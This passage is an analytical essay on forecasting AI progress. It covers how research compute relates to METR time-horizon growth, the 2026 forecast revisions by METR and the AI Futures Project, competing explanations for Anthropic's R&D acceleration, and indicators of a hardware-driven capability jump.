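They estimated *γ* at about 0.45 and cited an estimate of 0.95 for *λ*/*β*. With those numbers, the horizon's growth rate is about 0.89 times that of compute. If research compute grows 3.4-fold a year, the horizon doubles every 7.7 months, close to the seven months METR had observed. If the growth rate of compute halves, so that compute grows 1.84-fold a year, the doubling time rises to about 15 months.

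To check the power law, Whitfill and colleagues compared models within two open families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in each family share almost the same methods but differ in training compute. After they allowed for differences between families and tests, a single slope explained 91% of the remaining variation in time horizon. The gains levelled off somewhat among the largest models, although part of this may reflect how developers chose model size and training text.

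The researchers then applied the formula to OpenAI's spending plans, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. In the resulting forecast, AI reaches a one-month horizon in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years, because more of the remaining progress falls in the slow period. The delays are even longer if returns to training compute diminish.

The result assumes that compute for experiments, not the number of researchers, limits progress in methods. That assumption rules out an intelligence explosion on a fixed stock of chips, because adding AI researchers achieves nothing without more experiments. When Whitfill and colleagues let human staff contribute too, halving compute growth still cut the horizon's growth by about 45%. But OpenAI's staff was growing only 1.6-fold a year, and a large force of AI researchers would grow far faster.

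The formula also leaves out running costs, including the cost of the compute that serves customers, so cheaper chips matter only because they let a research budget buy more training and experiments. If spending kept growing 2.4-fold a year but chips stopped improving, a seven-month doubling time would lengthen to about ten months. If chips suddenly became ten times cheaper, a developer using the same methods could train a model with ten times as much compute, and its horizon would be about 2.8 times as long. That gain would arrive with the next training run, but a chip that only runs finished models wouldn't produce it.

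### Time horizons in 2026

Time horizons have since grown much faster than the formula predicts.

| Source of the estimate | Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whitfill and colleagues | 2019–2025 | 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| Greenblatt | 2024 | 185 days | 3.9-fold |
| Greenblatt | January–August 2025 | 135 days | 6.5-fold |
| AI Futures Project | early 2026 | 4–4.5 months | 6- to 8-fold |
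| METR | November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

The second and third rows come from Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). Greenblatt noted that several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's, and a large expansion of reinforcement learning, had produced no very large jump. The last row comes from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which found that the best public models can now do tasks of up to 27 hours if the answers are easy to check. At the new rate, models would reach tasks of a working month, or 167 hours, in about September 2027.

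If the horizon's growth rate were still proportional to the growth rate of research compute, a fall in the doubling time from 7 to 3.6 months would mean that research compute was growing almost 11-fold a year, not 3.4-fold. No published figure suggests growth that fast. A company can shift chips from serving customers to research, but only once. Either better methods and AI researchers contributed more than the formula accounts for, or longer horizons now take less extra compute than before 2025.

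Forecasting is also hard partly because progress is hard to measure. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, forecast that the best horizon would rise from about five hours to 24 by the end of the year. By March a new model had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called the forecast much too conservative. But METR's test had few tasks that long, and the 95% interval for the new model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's November estimate of 27 hours used new, harder tasks, so it doesn't show how far off Cotra's forecast was.

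The AI Futures Project, which published the *AI 2027* scenario, has shortened its forecasts several times this year. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group originally used time horizons to estimate how much effective compute fully automated coding would need. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explained in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows which horizon would be long enough, or whether any finite one would be. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies.

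In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. It defined this as AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without it. It also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outdo top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The main reason was a METR report, which the team took to imply that AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even the team's most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of such a speedup by November.

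Their simpler methods gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. Their full forecasting model gave February 2027 when they kept only the simulated histories that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up, and a later date when those histories also had to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May. The simpler methods mostly extend recent trends, such as the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI can do. These methods can't show what would happen if chips suddenly became ten times cheaper, because they don't separate the effect of chips from the other causes of those trends.

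### What sped up progress

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest look outsiders have had at the causes of faster AI progress. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises its findings. METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace. The factor ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of it. Outsiders can't check that estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

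Experiments are the main gap in this evidence. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that if AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had good reason to give them more compute for experiments. Tadepalli uses a formula from Greenblatt in which progress is proportional to

*L*<sup>0.55</sup>*R*<sup>0.45</sup>,

where *L* is research labour, human and AI, and *R* is research compute. For labour alone to double the pace, it would have to grow about 3.5-fold. If Anthropic expanded compute in step, each would only have to double, and labour would account for 55% of the acceleration. Applied to METR's 80%, that leaves AI with 44%, in line with Tadepalli's conclusion that its share is below half. The argument rests on Anthropic's incentives and not on figures for its compute, but it identifies what Anthropic would have to publish.

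In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread that is still growing, the LessWrong user nostalgebraist suggests a different explanation, large-scale reinforcement learning. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's doubled only in late 2025. Coding agents were too weak in 2024 to explain OpenAI's change, but reinforcement learning might explain both changes if Anthropic adopted it later. Epoch AI found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a program can check answers and reinforcement learning works best. METR also thinks that causes other than AI assistance mattered more in late 2025 than they do now.

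This explanation predicts that Anthropic's progress will continue at its new, faster rate without accelerating again. Mowshowitz thinks the unreleased models are already evidence against it. Public models alone could fit a single step at Claude Mythos Preview, but the acceleration looks more continuous with the internal ones included. A few more models should help settle this if companies report when they finished training the ones they don't release.

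Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that the METR report is evidence against the most extreme version of the bottleneck argument, in which extra research labour barely helps unless compute also grows faster. But the report doesn't rule out a limit that takes effect only when progress is several times faster than today. If there is such a limit, chips will matter more to the pace of research after AI has taken over most of the work than they do now.

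Cheaper hardware probably explains little of the acceleration directly. Computation per dollar has kept improving at close to its usual rate, which can sustain progress but can't speed it up. The indirect effect is harder to estimate. AI research assistants and reinforcement learning both use enormous numbers of tokens, so cheaper inference lets a company use more of each. It is just as hard to tell how much each cause contributed to the faster fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss.

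| Possible cause | Data that would help to isolate it |
|---|---|
| Better chips | Research output before and after a team moves to faster chips, with the same AI models and the same number of experiments |
| More spending | Monthly compute for training, experiments and AI assistants, reported separately |
| Better methods | New training runs that combine old methods with new amounts of compute, and the reverse |
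| AI-assisted research | Similar projects assigned at random to teams with and without the newest AI models |

The last experiment would require a company to slow some of its own projects. Each company already has the spending figures, which also matter for regulation. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress that is plausibly due to AI automating research, and not to faster growth in compute or other inputs. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. Tadepalli's figure would weaken Cotra's argument but strengthen the case for limiting research compute.

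### What should change a forecaster's mind

The most useful indicator is probably the gap in performance between cheap and expensive runs of the same model. If models given 100 times the usual budget keep solving many tasks that they fail at the usual one, and a program can check the answers, a sudden price cut would make those abilities widely available. Forecasters should then raise their probability of a hardware-driven jump. They should lower it if the largest budgets stop helping, or if people must spend weeks checking each result.

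Forecasters should also follow the cost of running one open model at a fixed speed with the same software. It normally falls by a factor of 1.3 to 2.3 a year, and a fall in that range should not change forecasts. A tenfold fall within a year would be new, but it would matter much more if a company could install the hardware responsible across its data centres in weeks.

The warning sign for speed would be a model that fails many valuable tasks in real time but succeeds when testers slow the tasks down by as much as a chip already in production would speed up the model. OpenAI's first Jalapeño racks should offer a more direct test. If OpenAI's researchers begin to finish projects much sooner after moving to the new racks, without new models or more experiments, the probability of a hardware-driven jump should rise a good deal. If their projects take about as long as before, something other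 than the speed of the models is holding them back, and even faster chips are unlikely to change that soon.
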